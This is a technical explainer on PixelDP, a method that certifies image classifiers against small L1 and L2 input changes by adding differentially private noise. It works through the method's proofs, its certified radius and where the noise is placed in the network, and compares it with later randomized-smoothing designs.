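# PixelDP and L1 certified robustness: how differentially private noise protects a classifier

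## What is an L1 robustness certificate, and what does differential privacy offer it?

PixelDP is a method for building classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues at Columbia University introduced it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). It adds random noise to an image, or to an early layer of the neural network that processes it, and classifies by the network's average output over many draws of the noise. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a theory developed to protect people whose records are in a database. For each input, PixelDP gives a size of change below which the predicted label stays the same. When that size is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values, the guarantee is an L1 robustness certificate.

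### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The classifier takes a list of numbers x (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels) and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label. The scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the prediction, f(x). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier give a different label. Researchers knew of such inputs for spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks by following the gradient of the model's objective.

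"Slightly" needs a measure. Write α for the list of changes, one entry per input value. The L1 norm of α adds up the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest single absolute change. These measures can disagree a great deal about the same alteration. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and if each runs from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 brightness levels, one brightness step is 1/255:

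| Change to the image | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 255 values move by one brightness step each | 1 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| All 3,072 values move by 1/3,072 each | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| All 3,072 values move by one brightness step each | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

An attacker with an L1 budget of 1 can therefore change a single colour value from zero to full brightness, or spread the change across all values, moving each by less than a tenth of a brightness step. Shifting every value by one full step is tiny in L∞ and no viewer would notice it, but its L1 size is twelve times the budget. L1 is suited to modelling an attacker who changes few values but may change them a lot. Since no value can move by more than 1, altering k values gives an L1 change of at most k.

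The L1 size of a change is never below its L2 size, so a guarantee against all L2 changes up to some size also covers all L1 changes up to that size. Converting an L1 guarantee to an L2 guarantee divides the guaranteed size by the square root of the number of values, or by about 55 for the small image above.

Modest changes to an image fool undefended networks. Lécuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave an example in the slides of their 2019 talk, also titled *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, using Inception-v3, a large Google network for the ImageNet photograph collection. A change of L2 size 0.52 switched the network's label for a photograph from "giant panda" to "teddy bear", and one of size 1.06 switched it to "teapot". In the paper's own tests, attacks of L2 size 0.5 lowered the network's accuracy from 77.5% to 11%.

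### A tested defence and a certified one

Researchers can test a defence by running the strongest attack they know against a set of test images and counting how many the classifier still gets right. The count holds only for that attack, and a better one can lower it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of published defences that more powerful attacks then broke. Its examples include Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed for each. Testers also have no known method that can, in general, efficiently find the worst possible change to an image. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that this search is NP-hard for networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero.

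A certificate is a proof about one input. For the L1 norm it has this form:

f(x + α) = f(x) for every α whose L1 norm is below r.

The number r is the certified radius of x. The guarantee holds however an attacker finds α, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But r is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the true distance may be much larger. A small radius can come from a fragile prediction or just from a loose proof.

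The certified radius varies from input to input, so summarizing a whole classifier in one figure requires a test set. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly. If six of those nine have a radius of at least 0.1, and three of the six have a radius of at least 0.2, then certified accuracy is 90% at radius 0, 60% at 0.1 and 30% at 0.2. The tenth image never counts, however large its radius, because its label is wrong. Certified accuracy gives a lower estimate of the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker, while testing the classifier with known attacks gives an upper estimate.

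The definition has two limits. First, the test set stands in for all the inputs a deployed system might meet, and Lecuyer and colleagues concede that the field has not settled which inputs count as plausible. Second, the guarantee covers only norm-bounded changes. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had mostly made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Such edits can easily exceed any small norm bound, and a certificate for small changes does not cover edits that do.

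PixelDP belongs to a wider family of methods called randomized smoothing, which classify by averaging a model's outputs over random noise. NIST lists randomized smoothing as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, along with adversarial training and formal verification, and credits Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing it. Randomized smoothing loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

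### Differential privacy, by way of a noisy count

Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes. Anyone who knows the status of every patient but one can subtract and learn the last patient's status. Differential privacy (DP) protects against this by randomizing the published number, so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any particular result. NIST calls DP a relatively mature technology, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it.

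For the formal definition, let A be a randomized computation and let ρ be a distance between databases. A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two databases d and d′ with ρ(d, d′) ≤ 1 and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Because d and d′ can swap places, the inequality bounds the change in probability in both directions. The parameter ε limits the ratio of the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, no outcome can become more than about 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1, no more than about 2.72 times. The parameter δ is an additive allowance on top of the ratio, and when it is zero the guarantee is pure DP. In the usual privacy setting, ρ counts the records in which two databases differ. PixelDP relies on the fact that the definition also works with other distances, including the L1 and L2 norms.

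The amount of noise the guarantee needs depends on the sensitivity Δ of the function g to which the noise is added, which is the largest change in the function's output per unit change in its input. Δ(p, q) denotes the sensitivity when the input change is measured in the p-norm and the output change in the q-norm, so Δ(1,1) uses L1 for both. The clinic's count has sensitivity 1, since altering one record changes it by at most 1.

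The Laplace mechanism adds to each output of g an independent draw of Laplace noise, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The density has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on either side; b is its scale, and its standard deviation is √2 times b. To get (ε, 0)-DP for all input changes up to size L, the scale must be

b = ΔL/ε.

To see why, let x and x′ be two inputs at most L apart, so that g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most ΔL. Shifting a Laplace density by a distance d changes it by a factor of at most e^(d/b) at any point, so the densities of the noisy output under x and x′ differ by a factor of at most e^(ΔL/b). Setting b = ΔL/ε makes this factor e^ε, as the definition requires. If g has several outputs, their factors multiply and the exponents add. The total exponent is then the sum of the absolute differences between g(x) and g(x′), divided by b. That sum is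 the L1 distance, which is why Laplace noise is paired with the L1 norm.

In the clinic, let ε = 0.5 and L = 1, so b = 2. If the true count is 40, the chance that the published figure exceeds 42 is 0.184. If one more patient has diabetes, the true count is 41 and the chance rises to 0.303, which is about 1.65, or e^0.5, times as high. An observer who sees a figure above 42 therefore learns only a little about that patient.

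If two records differ and the true count is 42, the chance of the noisy count exceeding 42 is 0.5, which is 2.72 (e^1) times the original 0.184. This is an example of group privacy, where a change twice as large doubles ε for the same noise. Lecuyer and colleagues write in one sentence that ε halves for attacks twice as big, but the formula beside it correctly doubles ε. Under pure DP, the exponent grows in proportion to the distance. When δ is above zero, the general group-privacy rule also increases δ, and does so faster than in proportion to the distance.

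Gaussian noise is the main alternative. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε, for ε ≤ 1,

and satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. Here Δ measures the output in L2. The allowance δ is unavoidable, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit far out in the tails, and δ has to absorb the small probability of landing there. Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 when they measured what noise does to accuracy. At those values σ is about 2.5 times ΔL, whereas Laplace noise with ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times ΔL. The two versions of Δ need not be equal, however. For a function with many outputs the L2 sensitivity can be much the smaller one, and the comparison may then turn in favour of Gaussian noise.

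Differential privacy also has a post-processing property, which matters for neural networks. Any computation on a DP output, however complicated, keeps the same ε and δ as long as it does not go back to the original data. For example, if the clinic rounds its noisy count, or announces only whether that count exceeds 42, the guarantee is not weakened. Any event in the processed result corresponds to some set S of noisy counts, and the inequality already holds for every S.

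### Pixels as records

PixelDP applies differential privacy to a classifier by treating the input image as the database and each pixel as a record. The classifier's list of scores replaces the published statistic, and two images a small distance apart replace two databases that differ in one person's record. PixelDP measures that distance with a norm instead of counting altered pixels, because pixel values can change by any amount. It uses the same inequality, but for robustness rather than to keep the image secret. If small changes to the pixels barely affect the distribution of outputs, an attacker limited to such changes has little influence over the outputs. The noise gives no privacy to the training examples, because the database is a single image at prediction time.

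Certified defences existed in 2018, but they depended on internal details of a network, such as its type of activation function, and had been tested only on small networks and datasets. Lecuyer and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would apply to any architecture and scale to a network like Inception. The post-processing property of differential privacy made this possible, because any computation can follow the noise without weakening the guarantee.

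If a network adds Laplace noise of scale b = 0.1 directly to each pixel value, the function before the noise is the identity, so its sensitivity Δ(1,1) is 1. Rearranging b = ΔL/ε then gives ε = L/b = 10L. For an L1 change of 0.05, the network satisfies DP with ε = 0.5, so no set of outputs can become more than 1.65 times as likely. For a change of 0.1, which is about 25 brightness steps in total over the whole image, ε is 1 and the factor is 2.72. For a change of 0.2, the factor is 7.4. PixelDP picks its label by average score, and a short lemma extends these bounds on probabilities to averages.

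## Why does a private score give a stable prediction?

Lecuyer and colleagues use a lemma they call the expected output stability bound to turn limits on probabilities into limits on averages. They prove it for a single score and then apply it to the scores of the top label and each other label.

### From probabilities to averages

Let A(x) be a random output that always lies between 0 and some bound B, such as the score a noisy network gives to one label. Suppose A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, and let x′ be an altered input within the distance that the guarantee covers. Lemma 1 states that

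E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + Bδ,

where E denotes the average over the noise.

The proof rewrites an average as a sum of probabilities. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten steps of 0.1 and put a threshold at the bottom of each. A score of 0.7 exceeds seven of the thresholds (0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.6), and seven times 0.1 gives back 0.7. The average score is therefore 0.1 times the sum, over all ten thresholds, of the probability that the score exceeds each one. This is exact for scores that are multiples of 0.1. Finer steps handle all other scores, and in the limit the sum becomes an integral:

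E[A(x)] = ∫₀ᴮ P(A(x) > t) dt.

For any threshold t, the outputs above t form a set S of possible outputs, so the DP inequality applies to them:

P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) > t) + δ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to B turns the left side into E[A(x)] and the first term on the right into e^ε · E[A(x′)]. The constant δ integrates to Bδ, which completes the proof.

The clinic's noisy count shows that the bound can be reached. If the count scores 1 when it exceeds 42 and 0 otherwise, the average score is the probability that the count exceeds 42. Adding one diabetic patient multiplies that probability by e^0.5, the largest factor the lemma allows at ε = 0.5.

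The lemma requires outputs that are never negative. For example, a pixel of value 0.01 with Laplace noise of scale 0.1 has an average of 0.01, and raising the pixel to 0.05 makes the average five times as large. For a change of that size ε is 0.4, so the lemma would allow a factor of at most 1.49. It does not apply here because the noisy pixel is often below zero. Lecuyer and colleagues give a separate version for outputs that can be negative.

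The PixelDP paper describes the property as "rather obvious but not previously enunciated", but others had used it. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018), a paper about protecting a model's training data, contains the same inequality and cites a 2017 paper by Feldman and Steinke for it. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) proves a related additive bound: under pure DP, the average of a loss bounded by 1 changes by at most e^ε − 1. The additive bound would be much less useful for a classifier, because at ε = 0.5 it would let a runner-up with an average score of 0.05 rise to 0.70, whereas Lemma 1 limits it to 0.082. PixelDP's contribution was to apply the inequality to the pixels of a single image.

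### The top label and its rivals

A classifier produces a list of scores, one per label. Lecuyer and colleagues call a noisy scoring function (ε, δ)-PixelDP if the list satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with respect to changes in the input's features. Picking one label's score is post-processing, so each score has the same guarantee, and Lemma 1 applies to it with B = 1.

An attacker can change the prediction by pushing the top label's average score down, pushing a rival's up, or doing both at once. Write pA(x′) for the top label's average score on the altered input. Lemma 1 gives pA ≤ e^ε · pA(x′) + δ, and rearranging this gives a floor:

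pA(x′) ≥ (pA − δ)/e^ε.

For a rival label i, use the lemma with x and x′ swapped, which the definition of DP permits. No rival has an average score above pB on the original input, so all of them share one ceiling:

pᵢ(x′) ≤ e^ε · pB + δ.

The top label still wins if its floor is above this ceiling. Multiplying both sides of that comparison by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives Proposition 1. The prediction is safe against every change that the DP guarantee covers if

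pA > e^(2ε) · pB + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor e^(2ε) contains one e^ε because the top label's score may fall and another because a rival's score may rise. In the δ term, the 1 comes from the allowance for the top label's loss. The e^ε comes from the allowance for a rival's gain, which grew when both sides were multiplied by e^ε.

The condition depends only on the two average scores and the two DP parameters, so the network's internal details matter only through the scores they produce. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes PixelDP as the first framework that the paper's authors know of to prove that randomized smoothing is a certified defence.

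The original proof contains a small error that doesn't affect the result. The label on its second step cites the upper bound on the other labels' scores, but that step uses the proposition's hypothesis.

### The L1 radius under Laplace noise

Laplace noise makes the condition much simpler. It gives pure DP, so δ is zero and the last term disappears. For L1 changes up to size L, with sensitivity Δ = Δ(1,1), the noise gives ε = ΔL/b. The condition becomes

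pA > e^(2ΔL/b) · pB.

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives the largest size the proof covers, which is PixelDP's certified L1 radius:

r = (b / 2Δ) · ln(pA/pB).

The same formula can be derived from the logarithms of the scores. With δ = 0, Lemma 1 means that the logarithm of any label's average score changes by at most Δ/b per unit of L1 change in the input. The gap between ln pA and ln pB can therefore shrink by at most 2Δ/b per unit, and the radius is the gap divided by this rate. A function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, as these logarithms do, is called Lipschitz. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (2021) cites two 2019 papers, by Salman and colleagues and by Levine and colleagues, which showed that smoothing certificates can in some cases be understood through this property.

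Return to the network with Laplace noise of scale b = 0.1 on its pixels, where Δ = 1. Suppose that for some image the top label has an average score of pA = 0.9 and the runner-up has pB = 0.05. The ratio is 18 and its logarithm is 2.89, so

r = 0.05 × 2.89 ≈ 0.145.

No L1 change smaller than this can alter the label. An attacker could move any 36 colour values by one brightness step each, or one value by 36 steps, and the prediction would stay the same. The floor and the ceiling from the proof show how the guarantee runs out:

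| L1 size of the change | ε | Top label's average is at least | Any rival's average is at most | Is the label certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.546 | 0.082 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.331 | 0.136 | Yes |
| 0.145 | 1.45 | 0.212 | 0.212 | The limit |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.122 | 0.369 | No |

At 0.2 the proof no longer rules out a change of label, though it does not show that one exists. Later proofs give larger radii for the same noise.

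The radius depends on the ratio of the two scores, so pairs with the same gap can have different radii. With this noise, scores of 0.7 and 0.3 give a radius of 0.042, while 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.080. The radius grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so a large radius requires a very large ratio. To double the radius in the running example without adding noise, the ratio would have to rise from 18 to 324. With pA at 0.9, the runner-up's score would then have to be below 0.003.

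If pB were exactly zero, the formula would correctly give an infinite radius. Laplace noise can turn the image into any set of pixel values, so a label with an average score of zero must score zero on almost every possible input. No change to the image could then make it the predicted label.

The radius depends on L and ε only through their ratio. In the running example, ε = 1 with L = 0.1 and ε = 10 with L = 1 give the same noise and the same radius. AIJack, a software library that implements PixelDP, computes the Laplace radius as L · ln(pA/pB)/(2ε), using estimated bounds in place of the exact averages. This matches the formula above because L/ε equals b/Δ.

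The original paper uses σ for two different quantities. Where Lecuyer and colleagues introduce Laplace noise, σ is its standard deviation, √2 · ΔL/ε. In their formula for the largest certified size, σ is the scale b = ΔL/ε. Putting the standard deviation into that formula would inflate every radius by a factor of √2. The radius in the example would come out at 0.204, which this proof does not support.

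### What δ costs

Gaussian noise needs a positive δ, and people who know δ from privacy work may read it as the probability that the certificate is wrong. Clément Canonne explains the source of that reading in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (2021). An algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of a database's records in full still satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 patients, it would expose 50 of them. Privacy engineers therefore usually keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. Canonne adds that the algorithms people use in practice do not fail in this catastrophic way, though the definition allows it.

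For a given ε, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) defines the smallest valid δ as the largest excess probability, P(S) − e^ε · Q(S), over all events S, where P and Q are the output distributions for the two inputs.

The worst case is mild for a classifier because its scores must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose that with probability δ the noise offers no protection and the attacker sets the scores. This can lower the top label's average score by at most δ and raise a rival's by at most δ. The condition in Proposition 1 already accounts for both changes, so the prediction is certain to be stable whenever that condition holds.

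With a nonzero δ, the top label needs a wider margin. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values Lecuyer and colleagues used in their accuracy tests, pA must exceed 7.39 · pB + 0.186. If the runner-up's average is 0.05, the top label needs more than 0.555, compared with 0.369 under pure DP with the same ε. A δ of 0.05 would be far too large for protecting medical records, but here it only makes some predictions harder to certify. In practice, a PixelDP certificate has a small chance of error, entirely because it relies on averages estimated from a limited number of runs.

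### Why the classifier averages its runs

For a given image, the average scores are fixed, so the label with the highest average is fixed too, but the result of one noisy run is random. Suppose each run gives a score of 1 to the label it picks and 0 to the others, which Lemma 1 permits because it requires only bounded scores. In the running example, pA = 0.9 then means that one run in ten picks a different label even though the image is unchanged. An attacker could submit the same image until that happened.

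A small alteration could make such errors more common. With an L1 change of 0.1, ε is 1, so the share of runs that pick another label could rise from 10% to 27%. The original label would still win the average easily. (Its share would be at least 73%, well above the floor of 0.331 in the table, because this calculation treats all the rivals as one event. Later proofs use slack of this kind to enlarge the radius.)

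The averaging also has to come after the network. Averaging many noisy copies of the image first would recover the original image, and the network would classify it with no protection.

In privacy work, repeated runs are a problem because each new answer computed from the same data uses up more of the privacy budget. Under the basic composition rule in *Composition of Differential Privacy*, the ε of each run adds up, so 300 runs at ε = 1 have a total ε of 300. The ratio of two probabilities is then limited only to e^300, which is too loose to be useful. If the clinic published 1,000 independent noisy counts, each with b = 2, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.09, and anyone could read off the true number of patients.

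PixelDP avoids this problem because it does not need to keep its input private. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that they never intended the averaging procedure to be differentially private. Lemma 1 uses the DP guarantee of a single run to limit how far the true average can move when the input changes. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of that average without changing the limit. In the running example, an attacker who saw the result of every run would learn the average scores very accurately, but would still need an L1 change of at least 0.145 to alter the label.

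## How is the noise placed inside the network?

Lecuyer and colleagues split a network in two at the point where the noise enters. The function g is everything before that point and h is everything after it, so the ordinary network computes h(g(x)). The PixelDP version computes

A(x) = h(g(x) + Z),

where Z holds one independent draw of Laplace or Gaussian noise for each number that g outputs. The designer has to bound the sensitivity of g only, because post-processing carries the guarantee through h, however large h is. Some earlier defences also relied on randomness, but without this accounting. One of them put noise in every layer, and Lecuyer and colleagues point out that a single layer is enough if the noise matches the sensitivity of what comes before it.

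The guarantee requires that h receive only the noisy values. Many networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in later. If a skip connection ran from g into h, clean values would reach h alongside the noisy ones. In the extreme case, h could compute its scores from the clean values alone. The network would then be as fragile as an undefended one, but the formula for the radius would give the same result. Skip connections that start and end inside h do not weaken the guarantee. PixelDP's networks for small colour photographs are ResNets, which contain many skip connections. PixelDP adds the noise after the first convolution, before any of these connections begins.

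### Four placements

The simplest option is to add the noise to the image itself, as in the running example, where g is the identity. This requires no change to the network's structure. The AIJack library does this by wrapping an existing model and adding noise to its input during both training and prediction.

The noise can also follow the first layer. This layer is usually convolutional or fully connected, and its sensitivity is easy to calculate because both types are linear. Any preprocessing of the image before the layer is also part of g. The ResNets originally standardized each image, typically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Low-contrast images have smaller standard deviations, so the division magnifies changes to them more, and no single sensitivity value fits all inputs. Lecuyer and colleagues removed this step, and the undefended networks were slightly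 more accurate without it.

The noise can in principle be placed deeper, because the sensitivity of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their sensitivities. A ReLU has sensitivity 1, so it can follow the first layer without increasing the bound. But the product can greatly overstate the true sensitivity. Suppose one layer turns a number x into two copies of x/2, and the next subtracts half the second copy from the first. Each layer has an L1 sensitivity of 1, so the product is 1. But the pair outputs x/4, which has a sensitivity of only 0.25. With five such pairs in a row, the product is still 1 but the true sensitivity is 1/1,024, so noise scaled to the product would be 1,024 times larger than necessary. Batch normalization, a common rescaling step in image networks, does not appear to suit bounds of this kind. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the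 noise early.

Their fourth option leaves the classifier's architecture unchanged and adds the noise in a separate auto-encoder placed before it. An auto-encoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, often after something has corrupted it. If it contains a PixelDP noise layer, its output is a cleaned-up image that satisfies DP, and any classifier that follows is post-processing. Lecuyer and colleagues used this approach to apply PixelDP to ImageNet. The auto-encoder's encoder had three convolutional layers, with the noise added after the first. They trained the auto-encoder separately, attached a pre-trained Inception-v3, and fine-tuned the combination for 20,000 steps with the auto-encoder's weights fixed. This took far less computation than training a noisy Inception from scratch, because the auto-encoder is much smaller than Inception.

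### The sensitivity of a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Column j of W holds the weights through which input value j affects the outputs, so raising that value by 1 changes the outputs by exactly column j. An attacker who splits an L1 budget of 1 among several inputs gets a weighted mixture of their columns. The mixture cannot be larger than the largest column in it, which gives

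- Δ(1,1) = the largest sum of absolute weights in any column of W (its 1-norm);
- Δ(1,2) = the largest square root of a sum of squared weights in any column (its 2-norm).

For example, a column with weights 0.6 and −0.8 has a 1-norm of 1.4 and a 2-norm of 1. Laplace noise requires the 1-norm, and Gaussian noise the 2-norm. For L2 attacks, the relevant sensitivity is Δ(2,2), the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a straight-line distance.

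A convolution is also linear, though its matrix is mostly zeros. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, a 5 × 5 kernel might move one pixel at a time (stride 1), with 3 input colour channels and 32 output channels. A colour value in the interior of the image falls under the kernel at 25 positions and contributes to all 32 output channels at each one, so its column of the matrix contains 25 × 32 = 800 kernel weights. Columns for values near the border contain fewer, so an interior column determines the sensitivity.

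Lecuyer and colleagues define a convolution's column as all the kernel weights belonging to one input channel. This gives the exact sensitivity at stride 1 but overstates it at longer strides, because each input value is then multiplied by only some of those weights. The first convolution of the ImageNet auto-encoder had a 10 × 10 kernel, 32 output channels and a stride of 2. Its column has 3,200 weights by this definition, but any one colour value is multiplied by at most 800 of them. The certificate remains valid, since overstating the sensitivity can only shrink the radius, but the layer's weights are smaller than they need to be.

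### Why training has to be constrained

If noise of a fixed scale is added after the first layer, training can easily reduce errors by making that layer's weights larger, so that the noise is small relative to the signal. Multiplying the weights by ten raises Δ from 1 to 10. With the scores and noise of the running example, the radius then drops from 0.145 to 0.0145. A program that still used Δ = 1 would report a radius ten times too large.

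Training can cancel the noise completely. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied PixelDP to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers with a linear layer called the patch embedding. Attention blocks then combine information across patches. Standard attention has no finite sensitivity if its inputs are unbounded. When the researchers added noise after the first attention block, accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, stayed at the noise-free level however much noise they used, but they could not certify any predictions because the sensitivity had no bound.

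PixelDP prevents this by keeping the sensitivity fixed throughout training. For L1 attacks, it normalizes the columns of the layer before the noise. With Laplace noise, it divides each column by its 1-norm, so a column with weights 3 and −1, whose 1-norm is 4, becomes 0.75 and −0.25. Training can still change the individual weights, but their absolute values always sum to 1. Noise added directly to the image needs no normalization, because there are no weights before it for training to inflate.

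For L2 attacks, Lecuyer and colleagues follow each training step with a projection that turns the weight matrix into a Parseval tight frame, a matrix whose singular values all equal 1. For convolutions, *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) explains that constraining the kernel, written as a matrix, does not constrain the whole layer, because overlapping positions reuse the same input up to k² times for a k × k kernel. The layer can then increase an L2 distance by a factor of up to k, which is five for a 5 × 5 kernel, and the weights or the certificate must account for this. L1 attacks don't need this correction because the column sums already count every position.

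### Why training has to include the noise

The proof only requires noise at prediction time, so in principle someone could train an ordinary network and add the noise afterwards. But when Lecuyer and colleagues removed the noise from training, certified accuracy fell almost to zero. The theorem still held, but a network trained on clean images gives erratic scores on noisy ones, and a radius above zero requires the top label's average score to stay clearly ahead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also describes a sharp fall in certified accuracy for models trained only on clean data, and concludes that smoothing in practice needs a model trained for noise or robustness.

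Each training step uses one draw of noise per image, and only prediction averages over many draws. Over many steps, the network trains on each image under many different draws, which raises its score for the correct label throughout the region the noise is likely to reach. This raises pA and lowers pB. The noise adds little training time, since a step took 0.65 seconds for the undefended ResNet and at most 0.66 seconds for the PixelDP versions.

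### What the constraint does to the signal

Fixing the sensitivity at 1 affects Laplace and Gaussian networks very differently. The figures below are calculated, not measured, for the 5 × 5 convolution with 800 weights per column. They assume that all the weights are equal and positive, that L = 0.1 and ε = 1, and that δ = 0.05 for the Gaussian case. Each output is a weighted sum of 75 inputs (25 positions in 3 colours), and the signal is the output for a pure white patch, where every input is 1.

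| | Laplace, Δ(1,1) = 1 | Gaussian, Δ(1,2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1/800 = 0.00125 | 1/√800 = 0.0354 |
| Signal from a white patch | 0.094 | 2.65 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.141 | 0.254 |
| Signal divided by noise | 0.66 | 10.5 |

The Gaussian network's noise is 1.8 times as strong, but its constraint permits weights √800, or about 28, times as large. Its signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 16 times as high.

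The comparison reverses if each column has one dominant weight. A column with a single weight of 1 and 799 zeros has a 1-norm and a 2-norm of 1, so both constraints allow the same signal, and the Laplace noise is smaller. Such a layer does little more than copy the colour channels, so adding noise after it is nearly the same as adding noise to the image. Trained layers fall between these extremes, and in PixelDP's L1 tests Laplace noise did better at a low noise level and Gaussian noise did better at a higher one.

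In Yan and colleagues' Vision Transformers, the weak signal stopped Laplace networks from learning at all. At L = 0.03, the lowest noise level they tried, accuracy was no better than guessing on every dataset, while the Gaussian networks, which they built for L2 attacks with Δ(2,2) = 1, trained normally. The signal after the patch embedding was about 4% of the Laplace noise, compared with 2.4 times the noise in the Gaussian network. They traced the gap to the ratio between the two norms used for scaling. For random initial weights it is roughly

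0.8 · Mk² / (√M + √N),

where M is the number of output channels, k the kernel width and N the number of inputs feeding each output. The numerator is the expected sum of absolute weights for one input channel and the denominator approximates the largest singular value. For the patch embedding the formula gives 118, and the measured ratio was 123. For the smallest of the three first layers they examined it was only 13, which helps explain why the original convolutional networks trained without trouble.

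Part of this failure comes from overcounting. Because patches do not overlap, each colour value is multiplied only by the 192 weights at one kernel position, but PixelDP defines the column sum over all 3,072 weights for the channel. If the weights were equal, counting only those 192 would allow a signal 16 times as strong and keep the L1 certificate valid.

Yan and colleagues also trained Laplace networks with the constraint on the largest singular value, and they learned normally on all three small-image datasets. The standard Laplace certificate no longer applied, though, because it needs an L1 bound on the layer's output. Converting the L2 bound to an L1 bound would multiply ε by the square root of the number of noisy values, about 111 here. They instead adapted an existing result for Laplace noise under an L2 sensitivity. If the layer's output can move by at most S in L2, the noise satisfies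 (ε, δ)-DP with

ε = S²/(2b²) + (S/b) · √(2 ln(1/δ)),

whatever the number of outputs. The result is a certificate against L2 changes. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 it needs noise with 1.47 times the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, so the researchers still recommend Gaussian noise when L2 robustness is the only goal.

### Later designs with internal noise

Scaling a layer down does not by itself improve its certificate. If g halves every change, a radius measured at the noise layer corresponds to twice that radius on the image, but g has also halved the signal. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) make this argument in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* and therefore use layers that preserve L2 distances. They mainly wanted to speed up certification, which can need 100,000 noisy runs. When the noise enters halfway through a network, each run only has to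 repeat the second half.

A weighted average replaced the usual sum of a block's input and output, to keep skip connections inside g from magnifying changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, one design cut the time per image from 11.2 to 7.9 seconds, but the average certified L2 radius fell from 0.472 to 0.444. Moving the noise deeper still cut the time to 6.1 seconds but reduced the radius to 0.387. Placing the noise very early gave radii roughly equal to those from noise on the image, and a few were slightly higher. On ImageNet the time halved, but the radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532 at the same noise level.

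*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) did obtain larger certificates. It adds Gaussian noise after the first convolution and its activation, and trains that first part to have low sensitivity around each image. The activation clips its outputs, so any output that stays at its floor or ceiling throughout the neighbourhood does not change when the input does. In the paper's three-input example, two of the three outputs stay constant for this reason. The sensitivity bound for the surrounding two-layer network is then 1, whereas multiplying the layers' overall sensitivities gives about 3.5 (the paper prints 4). This is how SPLITZ can gain more than it would from rescaling alone. The certified radius is the radius at the noise layer divided by the local sensitivity, capped at the size of the neighbourhood where that sensitivity holds.

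At an L2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, SPLITZ had a certified accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 22.0% for standard Gaussian noise on the input. The best earlier method in the comparison, which also adds noise to the input but trains an ensemble of models, reached 39.8%. The 3.4-point gap to that method is a fairer measure of what the placement adds, though it also reflects differences in training. SPLITZ loses its lead at small radii. At 0.25, it reached 71.3%, against 79.3% for a method that cleans the noisy input with a diffusion model and uses extra training data. On ImageNet, SPLITZ was likewise behind at the smaller radius of 1.0 (43.2% against 54.3%) and narrowly ahead at 2.0 (31.2% against 30.4%).

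Zhong and Tandon also tested noise at different layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At an L2 radius of 2.0, certified accuracy was 62.3% with the noise after the first layer, 51.0% after the second and 49.4% after the third. They attribute the decline to looser sensitivity bounds, the same problem that led Lecuyer and colleagues to recommend adding the noise early in the network.

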